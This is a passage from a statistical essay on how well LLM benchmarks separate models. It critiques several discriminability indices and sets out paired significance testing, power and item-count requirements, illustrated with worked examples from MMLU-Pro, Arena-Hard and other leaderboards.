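| MATH-500 | 49–87% | 71.5 | 11.9 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| ARC | 57–95% | 86.8 | 10.8 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

### Dividing by the mean

Qian and colleagues call AIME's discriminability exceptional and suspect a ceiling effect on MATH-500. But AIME's discriminability score is 4.7 times as high mainly because models' average score on it is so low. Dividing by the mean contributes a factor of 3.7, while the larger standard deviation, 14.8 points against 11.9, contributes only 1.2.

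The formula favours hard benchmarks. A standard deviation of 5 points adds 0.5 to the first factor when the models average 10%, but only 0.06 when they average 80%, so the same spread counts eight times as much on the harder benchmark. IFBench's index is almost three times ARC's, although the models' scores are closer together on IFBench.

Dividing by the mean is useful for comparing quantities in different units, such as the variation in people's heights and in their weights. Percentages of correct answers already share a scale. They can also be replaced by error rates without losing information, since a model that gets 87% right gets 13% wrong. The last column of the table uses error rates, which gives ARC 0.73 and AIME 0.18. The best and worst of the three original examples therefore switch places, although the models and questions are the same. The separation ratio would be the same for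 correct answers and errors.

Penalising easy benchmarks has some merit, since a test on which most models score above 90% leaves little room for better models to score higher. But this concerns future models, and a developer who cares about it can look at the highest score directly.

### A threshold unrelated to noise

The second factor is meant to count only gaps that matter in practice, so it requires two scores to differ by more than 0.02, but the number of problems this represents depends on the size of the benchmark. The published AIME scores are all multiples of 1/30, which confirms that the test has 30 problems. Each problem is worth 0.033, so any two unequal scores count as different. Of the 55 pairs of models, 51 pass and the other four are exact ties. On MATH-500, a pair counts only if one model solves at least 11 more problems than the other.

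Neither threshold is close to the noise level. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two scores is about as large as the standard error of one score. By that rule, a gap must be at least roughly 14 points on AIME and 4 on MATH-500 to be significant. On AIME, 28 of the 55 pairs of models are that far apart, compared with 43 on MATH-500. By this count, MATH-500 is better at telling models apart.

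It is also unclear how much the AIME scores would change in a second run. Qian and colleagues write that they used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most probable next word, but they list a temperature of 0.7 in their settings. At that temperature, a model could easily gain or lose a problem or two by luck.

The Discriminability Score is very uncertain with only 11 models. Qian and colleagues published 95% bootstrap intervals, and for eight of the 15 benchmarks the interval runs from below 0.2 to above 0.4, so the data fit both "minimal" and "good". The interval for ARC is 0.06 to 0.51. Its bootstrap average is 0.27, more than twice the published score of 0.11, although resampling the same 11 models should lower the average slightly, because drawing a model twice adds a pair with no gap. The intervals may come from a different set of models, perhaps one that includes the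 three extra models Qian and colleagues used as a check.

### Signal and noise during training

A more careful index comes from research on how to train language models. Developers can't afford to test every idea on a large model, so they start with small ones. To choose between two collections of training text, for example, they train a small model on each and use the collection whose model scores higher on a benchmark. This works only if large models trained on the same two collections would rank in the same order on that benchmark.

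Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to predict which benchmarks are good for this. They compare the spread between models with the fluctuation within one model's training:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of all models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / mean of those checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The model's ability changes little between the last few checkpoints, so most of the movement in its score is noise. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one billion-parameter model, accuracy on the harder part of ARC spanned 1.7 points. The index is signal divided by noise. Both contain a mean, and when the means are similar they roughly cancel, so the index favors hard benchmarks much less than the Discriminability Score does.

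Heineman and colleagues tested the index on models trained on 25 collections of text. They used the ranking of small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, to predict the ranking of billion-parameter models trained on the same collections. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that the small and large models put in the same order, and guessing would give 50%. They estimated noise from each small model's last five checkpoints and averaged the estimates over the models.

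Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone was correlated with it. Two examples suggest why. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, each model's score was steady, but the models scored close together. On the harder part of ARC, the models scored far apart, but each model's score fluctuated. Either problem can reverse a ranking, and detecting either requires looking at spread and noise together.

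This is much better evidence than exists for the Discriminability Score, because it ties the index to a decision that turned out right or wrong. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because Heineman and colleagues also tried 20 other measures of spread and chose the one that gave the highest correlation on these data. They report that many of the others did about as well, which makes this less of a concern. Some benchmarks also don't fit the correlation. In their results for models with a billion parameters, the easier part of ARC has a ratio of 21.0 and SQuAD, a reading test, has 23.8. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted 93% of the pairs correctly on the easier part of ARC but only 60% on SQuAD.

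They also changed the ratio deliberately by replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model. Small models that solve almost no mathematics problems can still differ in the probability they assign to the correct solutions. On Minerva MATH, the change raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and decision accuracy from 51% to 90%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The models and questions stayed the same, so the gain must come from the scoring.

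The range is an awkward measure of signal because it depends on the number of models. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected distance between the highest and lowest is about 2.3 standard deviations for five models and 3.9 for 25. Testing 25 models instead of five of the same kind therefore raises the ratio by about 70%, although the benchmark has not improved. Two ratios are comparable only if they come from the same number of models.

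A benchmark that can't separate its models still gets a ratio above zero. If 25 models were equally good and their final scores differed only by checkpoint noise, the highest and lowest scores would still be about 3.9 noise standard deviations apart. The ratios of 1.2 for GSM8K and 1.9 for Minerva MATH are below that baseline, so they are no evidence of any signal. This fits the benchmarks' decision accuracies, which are close to chance.

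Checkpoint noise also differs from the noise in a leaderboard. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, varying the random starting values in ten and the order of the training text in the other ten. Both kinds of noise were closely related to checkpoint noise, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86, so checkpoint noise is a good stand-in for random variation in training. But the checkpoints, like reruns of a benchmark, all use the same questions, prompt and scoring rule, so checkpoint noise leaves out variation from those sources. The decision-accuracy experiment leaves it out too, because the small and large models took the same tests.

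Most leaderboard users couldn't calculate the ratio, because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints of their commercial models. Heineman and colleagues limit their claims to predicting the performance of large models from that of small ones, and the ratio looks useful for that purpose.

### The average gap between two models

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use the simplest index of all. Their discriminability index is the average gap between two models, taken over all pairs:

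DI = sum of the gaps between all pairs / number of pairs

Statisticians call this the Gini mean difference. It is the same for success rates and error rates because it doesn't divide by the mean. A value of 0.27 means that two models picked at random differ by 27 percentage points on average. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest treating values below 0.05 as strong saturation, 0.05 to 0.10 as early signs of compression, 0.10 to 0.20 as healthy discrimination, and higher values as strong discrimination.

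The index was introduced for ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check and repair logical proofs. In one task, a model reads 300 short proofs and must decide whether each is correct and, if not, find the first error. The 24 models scored between 23% and 94%, and the index is 0.27.

The top eight models are closer together than that average suggests. They scored between 86% and 94%, and the average gap among them is 2.9 points, which would put the task in the lowest band. Eight equally good models at that level would differ by one or two points by chance alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge the tight clustering at the top. They distinguish ceiling saturation, when the best two or three models reach about 95%, from discriminative saturation, when most models pass 90%, and argue that only the second makes a benchmark obsolete. That is reasonable for someone choosing among all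 24 models, but ceiling saturation is what matters when choosing between the best two.

In the five-model example, the average gap is 1.84 points on the 10-point scale, so the index is 0.18, which counts as healthy. The four gaps between E and the other models account for 15.0 of the 18.4 points in the sum. Without E, the index falls to 0.06. Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn that the index depends on which models are included, and that comparisons between benchmarks should ideally use the same set.

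The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average gap between pairs of scores divided by twice the mean score. *KOR-Bench* (2024), a reasoning benchmark, used it to check how spread out the models' scores remained on smaller subsets of its questions. *Cetvel* (2025) applied it to tests of Turkish. The coefficient was 0.039 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 0.080 for classifying texts and 0.090 for multiple-choice questions, which *Cetvel* takes as a sign that these categories are of limited use for telling models apart. Correcting grammar, translating, and finding answers in a text had the highest coefficients.

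Like the Discriminability Score, the Gini coefficient favours tests on which the models score low. Categories can also be too coarse a unit, since the coefficients for individual multiple-choice tests in *Cetvel* ranged from 0.03 or lower to 0.34 or higher.

### The Benchmark Health Index

The indices above rank benchmarks by how a fixed group of models scored on them. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses scores that companies had already published, covering 158 benchmarks and 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The index gives roughly equal weight to how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for improvement, and how widely companies report it for capable models. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, ranked first.

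Only the first part concerns telling models apart. It combines two numbers:

- the share of model pairs whose gap is more than 2% of the range between the highest and lowest score
- the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores, divided by 100

The second number avoids several of these faults. It leaves out the most extreme models, doesn't divide by the mean, and doesn't keep growing as more models are added. The first scales its threshold with each benchmark's range rather than its noise. If all the scores moved a hundred times closer together, the threshold would shrink by the same factor and the share of pairs would stay the same. A benchmark on which the models differ by hundredths of a point can therefore do as well as one on which they differ by tens of points.

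Zhu and colleagues point out that the share of pairs can take only a few values when few models have reported scores. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has scores for only four of the models. All six pairs passed the threshold, so its share is 1.0, the maximum, compared with 0.91 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has scores for 56 models. Zhu and colleagues classify HumanEval as saturated, yet its discrimination score, which also includes the second number, is 0.55, higher than the 0.46 of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with scores for 47 models. They rescale and reweight the two numbers partly because the share can take so few values, but this doesn't correct a perfect score based on six pairs.

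To check robustness, they added random noise to all the scores and recomputed the index. With a standard deviation of 0.10, or 10 points if scores run from 0 to 100, the new ranking of benchmarks correlated at 0.92 with the old one. They consider this a strength, which it is if the concern is whether small reporting errors would upset the ranking. But errors of 10 points would make it impossible to order most neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so an index of how well benchmarks discriminate ought to change substantially when such errors are added.

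The data already contain some noise of this kind. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that companies test their models with different prompts and settings, and don't always disclose them. These differences widen the spread of reported scores, and the index counts the extra spread as discrimination.

### Equal models also spread out

An index without a noise term can't separate real differences from luck, because equally good models rarely get equal scores. Suppose 11 models take a 30-problem test and each has a 20% chance of solving any problem, which is close to the real average score on AIME. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The table shows roughly what each index would give on average for these models, next to a published value for a real benchmark.

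| Index | Eleven equal models | A real benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability Score | 0.32 | 0.16 (MATH-500) |
| Average gap between two models | 0.08 | 0.27 (checking proofs) |
| Share of pairs more than 2% of the range apart | 0.87 | 0.75 (MMLU-Pro) |
| Distance from 10th to 90th percentile | 0.16 | 0.14 (MMLU-Pro) |

A test of equal models, where there are no differences to detect, would thus get twice the Discriminability Score of MATH-500 and score higher than MMLU-Pro on both components of the discrimination part of the Benchmark Health Index. The average gap does better in this example, but it would rise to 0.10, the start of the "healthy" band, if the equal models solved half of the problems instead of a fifth.

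The Discriminability Score that luck alone would produce depends mostly on the number of items. Eleven equally able models at the average level of MATH-500 would get a score of only about 0.02 on its 500 problems. The actual score of 0.16 is about nine times that, while AIME's 0.74 is little more than twice what luck alone would produce there.

For tests marked right or wrong, Miller's formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the missing noise term without new data. Averaged over the 11 models, the standard error is 6.7 points on AIME and 1.9 on MATH-500. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance, as in the five-model example, gives a separation ratio of about 2.1 for AIME and 6.3 for MATH-500. Both ratios are probably too low, because the formula ignores that all the models faced the same problems, and neither ratio allows for a change of prompt. But MATH-500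 separates these 11 models about three times as well as AIME does, whereas the Discriminability Score ranks AIME higher.

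## Testing each pair of models

The F of 38.6 for the five-model table shows that the models are not all equal, but someone reading a leaderboard usually wants to know whether one particular model is better than another. This requires a test for each pair, and five models make ten pairs.

### Ten pairs from the five-model table

Each average in the table comes from four ratings with a residual variance of 0.307, and a gap contains the noise of two averages, so

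standard error of a difference = √(2 × 0.307/4) = 0.39

The residual variance is itself uncertain, because it has only 12 degrees of freedom. For a test at the 5% level, the multiplier is therefore 2.18 instead of 1.96, and two models differ significantly if they are at least 2.18 × 0.39, or 0.85 points, apart. These are the ten gaps:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
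| B | | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| C | | | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| D | | | | 3.2 |

Five of them reach 0.85: the four that involve E, and A's lead over D.

Each of the ten tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, though, so if the five models were equally good, at least one pair would still appear significantly different about a quarter of the time. Twenty equally good models make 190 pairs, and on average nine or ten of those would appear significantly different by chance if the tests were uncorrected. Demšar (2006) looked through the 1999–2003 proceedings of a leading machine learning conference and found many otherwise excellent papers that drew their conclusions from a table of uncorrected tests on all pairs.

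Tukey's correction bases its threshold on the gap between the best and worst averages. If all five models were equal, that gap would exceed 4.51 standard errors of a single average only 5% of the time. No other pair can be further apart, so using this threshold for all ten pairs keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The threshold is 4.51 × 0.277, or 1.25 points. Only four gaps reach it, and all four involve E. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. It gives a slightly stricter threshold of 1.34 points and the same four pairs.

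So chance would produce an F this large about once in a million times, yet the table can't establish the order of any two of its top four models. F can even be significant when no pair of models differs significantly, since Tukey's test is generally less powerful than the F-test, as NIST points out.

A's lead over D is weaker evidence than the uncorrected test suggests, because E's zero residuals lower the pooled estimate of noise. If we estimate the noise from the other four models alone, the residual mean square rises to 0.41 and the uncorrected threshold rises to 1.02, slightly above A's lead of 1.0.

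Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A company that decided in advance to compare B with D is running one test, so 0.85 is the right threshold. Anyone who looks through all ten gaps for significant ones, as most people do when they read a leaderboard, needs Tukey's threshold of 1.25.

### Swap rates and discriminative power

Search engine researchers were comparing systems pair by pair long before language models had leaderboards. In their test collections, which resemble benchmarks, every system searches the same documents for the same queries, called topics, and is scored using human judgments of which documents are relevant. A collection often has only about 50 topics, so researchers worried early on that different topics would have produced a different winner.

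*Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) introduced the swap rate, which is how often two systems' order on one set of topics reverses on another. *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error* (Voorhees and Buckley, 2002) estimated this rate for different numbers of topics and different gaps in score. Voorhees and Buckley could measure it directly only for sets of up to 25 topics and had to extrapolate beyond that. The rates were higher than they had expected.

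Swap rates depend on the size of the true gap between two systems relative to the standard error of the difference. If the gap equals one standard error, the better system wins on 84% of topic sets, so two sets disagree about the order 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 27%, of the time. If the gap is two standard errors, the disagreement rate falls to about 4%.

Studies disagree on how many topics are needed. *A few good topics* reports that researchers in 1976 considered fewer than 75 queries of little use and 1,000 sometimes necessary, that Buckley and Voorhees wanted at least 25 and preferably 50, and that a later study of statistical power arrived at 150.

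Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, replaced the swap rate with discriminative power, the share of system pairs whose difference is statistically significant. Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, called the swap method "somewhat ad hoc" but found that the two approaches generally gave consistent results. In the five-model table, discriminative power is 50% without a correction and 40% with Tukey's.

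Sakai's first software tested every pair separately. His later toolkit tests all pairs together with a randomised version of Tukey's method, which NTCIR (2016) describes as more appropriate. For each topic, the program shuffles the scores among the systems, which should make little difference if the systems are equally good. It then recomputes each system's average and records the gap between the highest and the lowest. After thousands of shuffles, the significance threshold is the gap that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The method would suit AI benchmarks well, because it needs only a table of each model's score on each item and doesn't assume normally distributed noise.

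Information retrieval researchers have mainly used discriminative power to choose between scoring formulas. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, applied several formulas to five collections, each with 58 to 129 systems. Scoring by the share of relevant documents among the first ten results separated 59% of pairs on average. For the same systems and topics, nDCG, a formula that also credits relevant documents further down the first 1,000 results, separated 70%.

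Webber and colleagues warn that very weak systems inflate the percentage, because almost every strong system beats them significantly. They also warn that a formula that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative without measuring search quality.

### Arena-Hard's three measures

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar percentage to language model evaluation with its benchmark, Arena-Hard. The benchmark has 500 demanding prompts selected from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's response with a fixed baseline's, GPT-4-0314, twice, swapping the order of the responses. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline, and resampling the verdicts gives a 95% interval for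 that score.

Their first measure is separability, the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 pairs (87.4%) and MT-Bench separated 43 (22.6%). Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, use "separability" differently, to mean how easily one can distinguish two models' responses to a single prompt.

Much of Arena-Hard's advantage probably comes from its size and from comparing responses instead of grading them one at a time. Li and colleagues tried two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena, with one verdict per prompt. The random sets separated 75% and 76% of pairs, and the selected prompts separated 80.5% under the same conditions, so choosing demanding prompts added only about five percentage points.

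Selecting the prompts improved their second measure, agreement with confidence, much more than the first. This measure compares a benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes. A pair of models scores 1 if both sources separate it and agree on the winner, −1 if both separate it and disagree, and 0 if either fails to separate it. The average score was 58% and 66% for the two random sets and 84% for the selected prompts.

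Li and colleagues must have left some pairs out of their published averages, although the definition requires all 190. A pair that either source fails to separate scores 0, so the average can't exceed the lower of the two separabilities. Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% of pairs, yet Arena-Hard's reported agreement is 90.9%. MT-Bench's agreement of 26.6% also exceeds its separability. The omission makes these figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

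The third measure, the pairwise Brier score, uses probabilities instead of a yes-or-no verdict. For each pair, the resampled scores give a probability that model i is worse than model j. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the Chatbot Arena result, which is 1 if i ranks below j and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average penalty over all pairs, and lower is better. A benchmark that gives the right winner a 90% chance receives a penalty of 0.01 for that pair, and one that gives it 60% receives 0.16. If the favoured model is the wrong one, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, so confident mistakes are penalised more heavily. Giving each model in every pair a 50% chance would yield a score of 0.25.

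| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval, although it separates only about a quarter as many pairs. MT-Bench's wide intervals keep its probabilities closer to 50%, so the Brier score probably penalizes it less when it has the order wrong. Both the Brier score and agreement with confidence treat Chatbot Arena's order as the truth, and neither measures whether an LLM judge rewards the right qualities.

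### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Suppose two scores have the same standard error. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its score, so the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors. If the scores are independent, a direct test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.77 standard errors.

If two similar models answer the same items, the direct test typically needs only about 1.96, by Wang's rule of thumb.

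| Rule | Gap needed, in standard errors of one score |
|---|---|
| 95% intervals don't overlap | 3.92 |
| 5% test of the difference, independent scores | 2.77 |
| 5% test of the difference, same items (typical) | 1.96 |

The non-overlap rule thus amounts to testing independent scores at the 0.6% level and scores on the same items at about the 0.01% level, so it misses many real differences. If a direct test on shared items would detect a true gap 80% of the time, the two intervals would separate only about 13% of the time.

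Some strictness is useful on a leaderboard with many pairs. For independent scores with plenty of data, Tukey's threshold is 3.86 standard errors for five models and 5.01 for 20. The threshold for non-overlapping intervals is 3.92 regardless of the number of models, so its close match with Tukey's at five models is a coincidence.

Arena-Hard's rule is also easier to meet when one of the two models is the baseline. The baseline has a win rate of exactly 50% against itself, with an interval of zero width, so another model separates from it whenever that model's own interval excludes 50%. On the 2024 leaderboard, Qwen2-72B was 3.1 points below the baseline and counted as separate from it. GPT-4o mini led Mistral Large by 4.5 points, but the two did not count as separate because their intervals overlapped by 0.1 points.

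Wang objects more generally to measuring every model's noise against one baseline. Two models may give nearly identical answers that differ greatly from the baseline's. Each model then has a wide error bar, even though the noise in the difference between the two is small. A single error bar per model can't represent this. Wang found few such cases in practice, so error bars are usually a workable approximation.

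### Comparing two models item by item

A paired test directly compares two models on the same items. When items are marked right or wrong, only those that exactly one model solves provide information about which model is better.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the example of one model that solves 65% of items and another that solves 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. On 1,000 items, this would look roughly as follows:

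| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 460 | 190 |
| First model wrong | 140 | 210 |

The 670 items on which both models succeed or both fail don't affect the gap. Of the other 330, only the first model succeeds on 190 and only the second on 140. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √330, or about 18. The actual difference is 50, which is 2.75 standard deviations, so p is 0.006. This is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947.

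The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. When items allow partial credit, Miller's item-by-item differences or resampling can replace McNemar's test.

The variance of the difference on one item can also be written with the two success rates, p and r, and their correlation ρ:

variance of the difference = p(1 − p) + r(1 − r) − 2ρ√(p(1 − p) × r(1 − r))

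For the example, this gives 0.2275 + 0.24 − 0.14, or 0.327. With a correlation of zero, it would be 0.4675.

### How many items a gap requires

A significance test limits false positives, but a benchmark can still miss a real difference between two models. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

Suppose the true gap between two models is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Luck moves the measured gap above the true one half of the time and below it the other half, so the test comes out significant only 50% of the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The total is 2.80 standard errors. Since the standard error is the standard deviation of the item differences divided by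 √N, the number of items required is

N* = (2.80 × standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

For the 65% and 60% models, N* is 7.85 × 0.327/0.05², or 1,028 items. If the models' results were uncorrelated, it would be about 1,470. A benchmark with half of the 1,028 items would detect a true 5-point gap about half the time. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of items required. For two models like these, 500 items can detect a gap of about 7 points with 80% power, and 10,000 items can detect a gap of 1.6 points.

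The same calculation applies to the number of raters. In the five-model table, detecting a true gap of 0.8 between B and D with 80% power would take about eight raters like the existing four, and detecting a gap of 0.2 between A and B would take about 120.

Kotawala turns this into a measure for published leaderboards, the resolution ratio:

q = N/N*

The ratio q is N/N*, where N is the number of items in the benchmark and N* is the number it would need to detect a gap as large as the one observed between the two models. A pair is "resolved" if q is at least 1. If q is 0.5, the benchmark would need twice as many items to resolve the pair.

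For a single pair, q contains no information beyond the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. If z is the observed gap divided by its standard error, then q = (z/2.80)², so q determines the p-value and vice versa. A result right at the 5% level has a q of 0.49, and a q of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.005, so "resolved" is a stricter label than "significant at the 5% level". The advantage of q is that a benchmark developer can read the required size directly from it, and that adjustments for many comparisons or for grouped items multiply N*.

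Because N* depends on the square of the observed gap, it is very unstable when the gap is small. On Winogrande, which tests whether models can work out what a pronoun refers to, Mistral-7B solved one more of the 1,267 items than Llama-3-8B, which gives an N* of 2.4 million. If Mistral had solved one further item that Llama missed, N* would have been about 600,000. Such values show only that the benchmark has far too few items to separate the two models. When planning a benchmark, it is better to decide beforehand which gap would matter to users and compute N* for that gap.

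A benchmark can also be larger than it needs to be. Sakai (2016), in *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, calls an experiment overpowered if it has so many items that even an extremely small difference becomes statistically significant. A high q therefore doesn't show that a gap is large enough to matter.

### What two leaderboards could resolve

Kotawala applied the ratio to two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with openly available weights. Kotawala took five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks from the first version, which gave 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved: all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. These boundaries depend on benchmark size and would not hold for a benchmark with 100 items.

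On HellaSwag, Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by a borderline 0.46 points. Gemma alone solved 295 items and Llama alone 249. One version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054, so the gap's significance depends on which formula is used. The q for this comparison is 0.50, meaning the benchmark has half the items it needs. It seems more useful to report that here than to declare the result significant or not.

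The second version supplied the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. Kotawala tested the nine pairs of neighbours.

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation | Items needed | Items needed if grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 433 | 13,621 |
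| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

If we treat the items as independent, four of the nine pairs need more than 12,032 items and are unresolved. In one of the four, the difference between the models in eighth and ninth place is still significant at the 5% level (p = 0.007).

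The size of the gap is a poor guide to the number of items needed. The gap between fifth and sixth place is larger than the gap between first and second, but detecting it takes more than three times as many items. The top two models, calme-3.2 and calme-3.1, are versions of the same model and mostly solve the same items. Their 95% intervals overlap, so separability would count them as inseparable, yet the paired test gives a p-value of about one in ten trillion. Wang warned about this situation, which is probably common on leaderboards where many entries derive from a few base models.

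A Bonferroni correction for the nine pairs of neighbours leaves the number of unresolved pairs at four. Correcting for all 45 pairs among the ten models multiplies every N* by about 2.14. Kotawala notes that the four pairs remain unresolved, but the pair in fifth and sixth place would now need about 12,400 items, so it becomes unresolved too.

All these models are now old, but Kotawala also tested four more recent ones, including GPT-5.5, on a sample of MMLU-Pro. Of the three pairs of neighbours, only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 were unresolved, with a gap of 2.8 points on 1,350 items. The sample originally had 3,000 items, but Kotawala dropped every item on which any model's run produced an error, so the remaining items may not be typical.

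### Items that come in groups

MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, with about 859 items in each. If one model is especially strong in law, it will tend to win on many of the law items, so those items are not independent evidence about its general ability. The usual correction multiplies N* by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average items per group − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in the item differences that lies between subjects. It is only 0.036 for the models in fourth and fifth place, but with 859 items per subject it produces a design effect of 31.5, so the 12,032 items contain about as much information as 380 independent ones. The required number of items rises from 433 to 13,621, which is more than the benchmark has, so the gap of 6.6 points becomes unresolved. The pair in fifth and sixth place also becomes unresolved, which brings the number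 of unresolved pairs to six of nine.

Of the two new cases, the 6.6-point gap is still significant at the 5% level when we convert q back to a test, but the 1.9-point gap between fifth and sixth place no longer is.

The count depends heavily on how the items are grouped. With random groups, it returned to four of nine, as expected. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping the items by difficulty gave nine. When Kotawala resampled the 14 subjects, the count was five or six in 99.9% of cases, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual subjects. However, this check assumes that grouping by subject is the right choice.

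This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, so whether to use it depends on what the score is supposed to represent. It is appropriate for someone who takes MMLU-Pro as a measure of general knowledge and wants to know whether the better model would also win on a test with other subjects. Someone who cares about exactly these 14 subjects can treat them as fixed, and then a model's strength in law is part of what the benchmark measures. For that reader, the uncorrected count of four is closer to the right answer. Grouping questions by difficulty is less convincing, because hardly anyone would build another benchmark by sampling a few difficulty levels.

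### Unresolved pairs and uncertain ranks

Failing to detect a difference between two models is weak evidence that they are equal, so printing unresolved pairs as ties can be misleading. In the uncorrected tests on the five-model table, A and C don't differ significantly, and neither do C and D, but A is significantly better than D. Printing the first two pairs as ties would imply that A equals D, which contradicts the third result.

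Confidence intervals for the gap avoid this problem. On Winogrande, Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 1.3 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 3.4. The pair is unresolved, and Gemma might well be 3 points better. The models in third and fourth place on MMLU-Pro are also unresolved, but the interval for their gap runs only from about −0.02 to 0.22 points, so they can be treated as equal if a quarter of a point is negligible. Claiming a tie therefore requires choosing the largest negligible gap in advance and checking that the whole interval stays within that distance of zero.

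The same tests can give a range of plausible ranks for each model. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

| Model | Printed rank | Range, uncorrected tests | Range, Tukey's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| B | 2 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
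| D | 4 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These ranges depend on what the tests assume about noise. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini modify the tests to study different sources of uncertainty in MMLU. They find that models' ranks vary substantially from subject to subject, and argue that anyone naming the best model has to take this variation into account.

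## How the choice of models and items changes the result

Every statistic so far describes a benchmark together with the models tested on it. Removing model E from the five-model table shows how much those models affect the result. The 16 ratings of A, B, C and D do not change.

| | All five models | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square for models | 11.84 | 0.787 |
| Residual mean square | 0.307 | 0.409 |
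| F | 38.6 | 1.9 |
| Separation ratio (G) | 6.13 | 0.96 |
| Reliability, average of four raters | 0.974 | 0.48 |
| Consistency ICC, one rater | 0.904 | 0.19 |

Four equally good models would produce an F of 1.9 or more about one time in five. The raters' reliability, as measured by the ICC, has gone from excellent to nearly useless, although no rating changed.

G falls almost entirely because the spread is smaller. The true standard deviation drops from 1.70 points to 0.31, while the standard error of an average rises only from 0.28 to 0.32. The standard error rises because E's zero residuals no longer lower the noise estimate. Even if the residual mean square had stayed at 0.307, G would have fallen to 1.25.

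Both columns are correct, so a published G or ICC means little without a list of the models behind it.

### Restriction of range

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the example of a test that is less reliable among university students than among everyone of the same age. The test is just as precise for the students, but they differ less from one another, so the same noise is a larger share of the variance.

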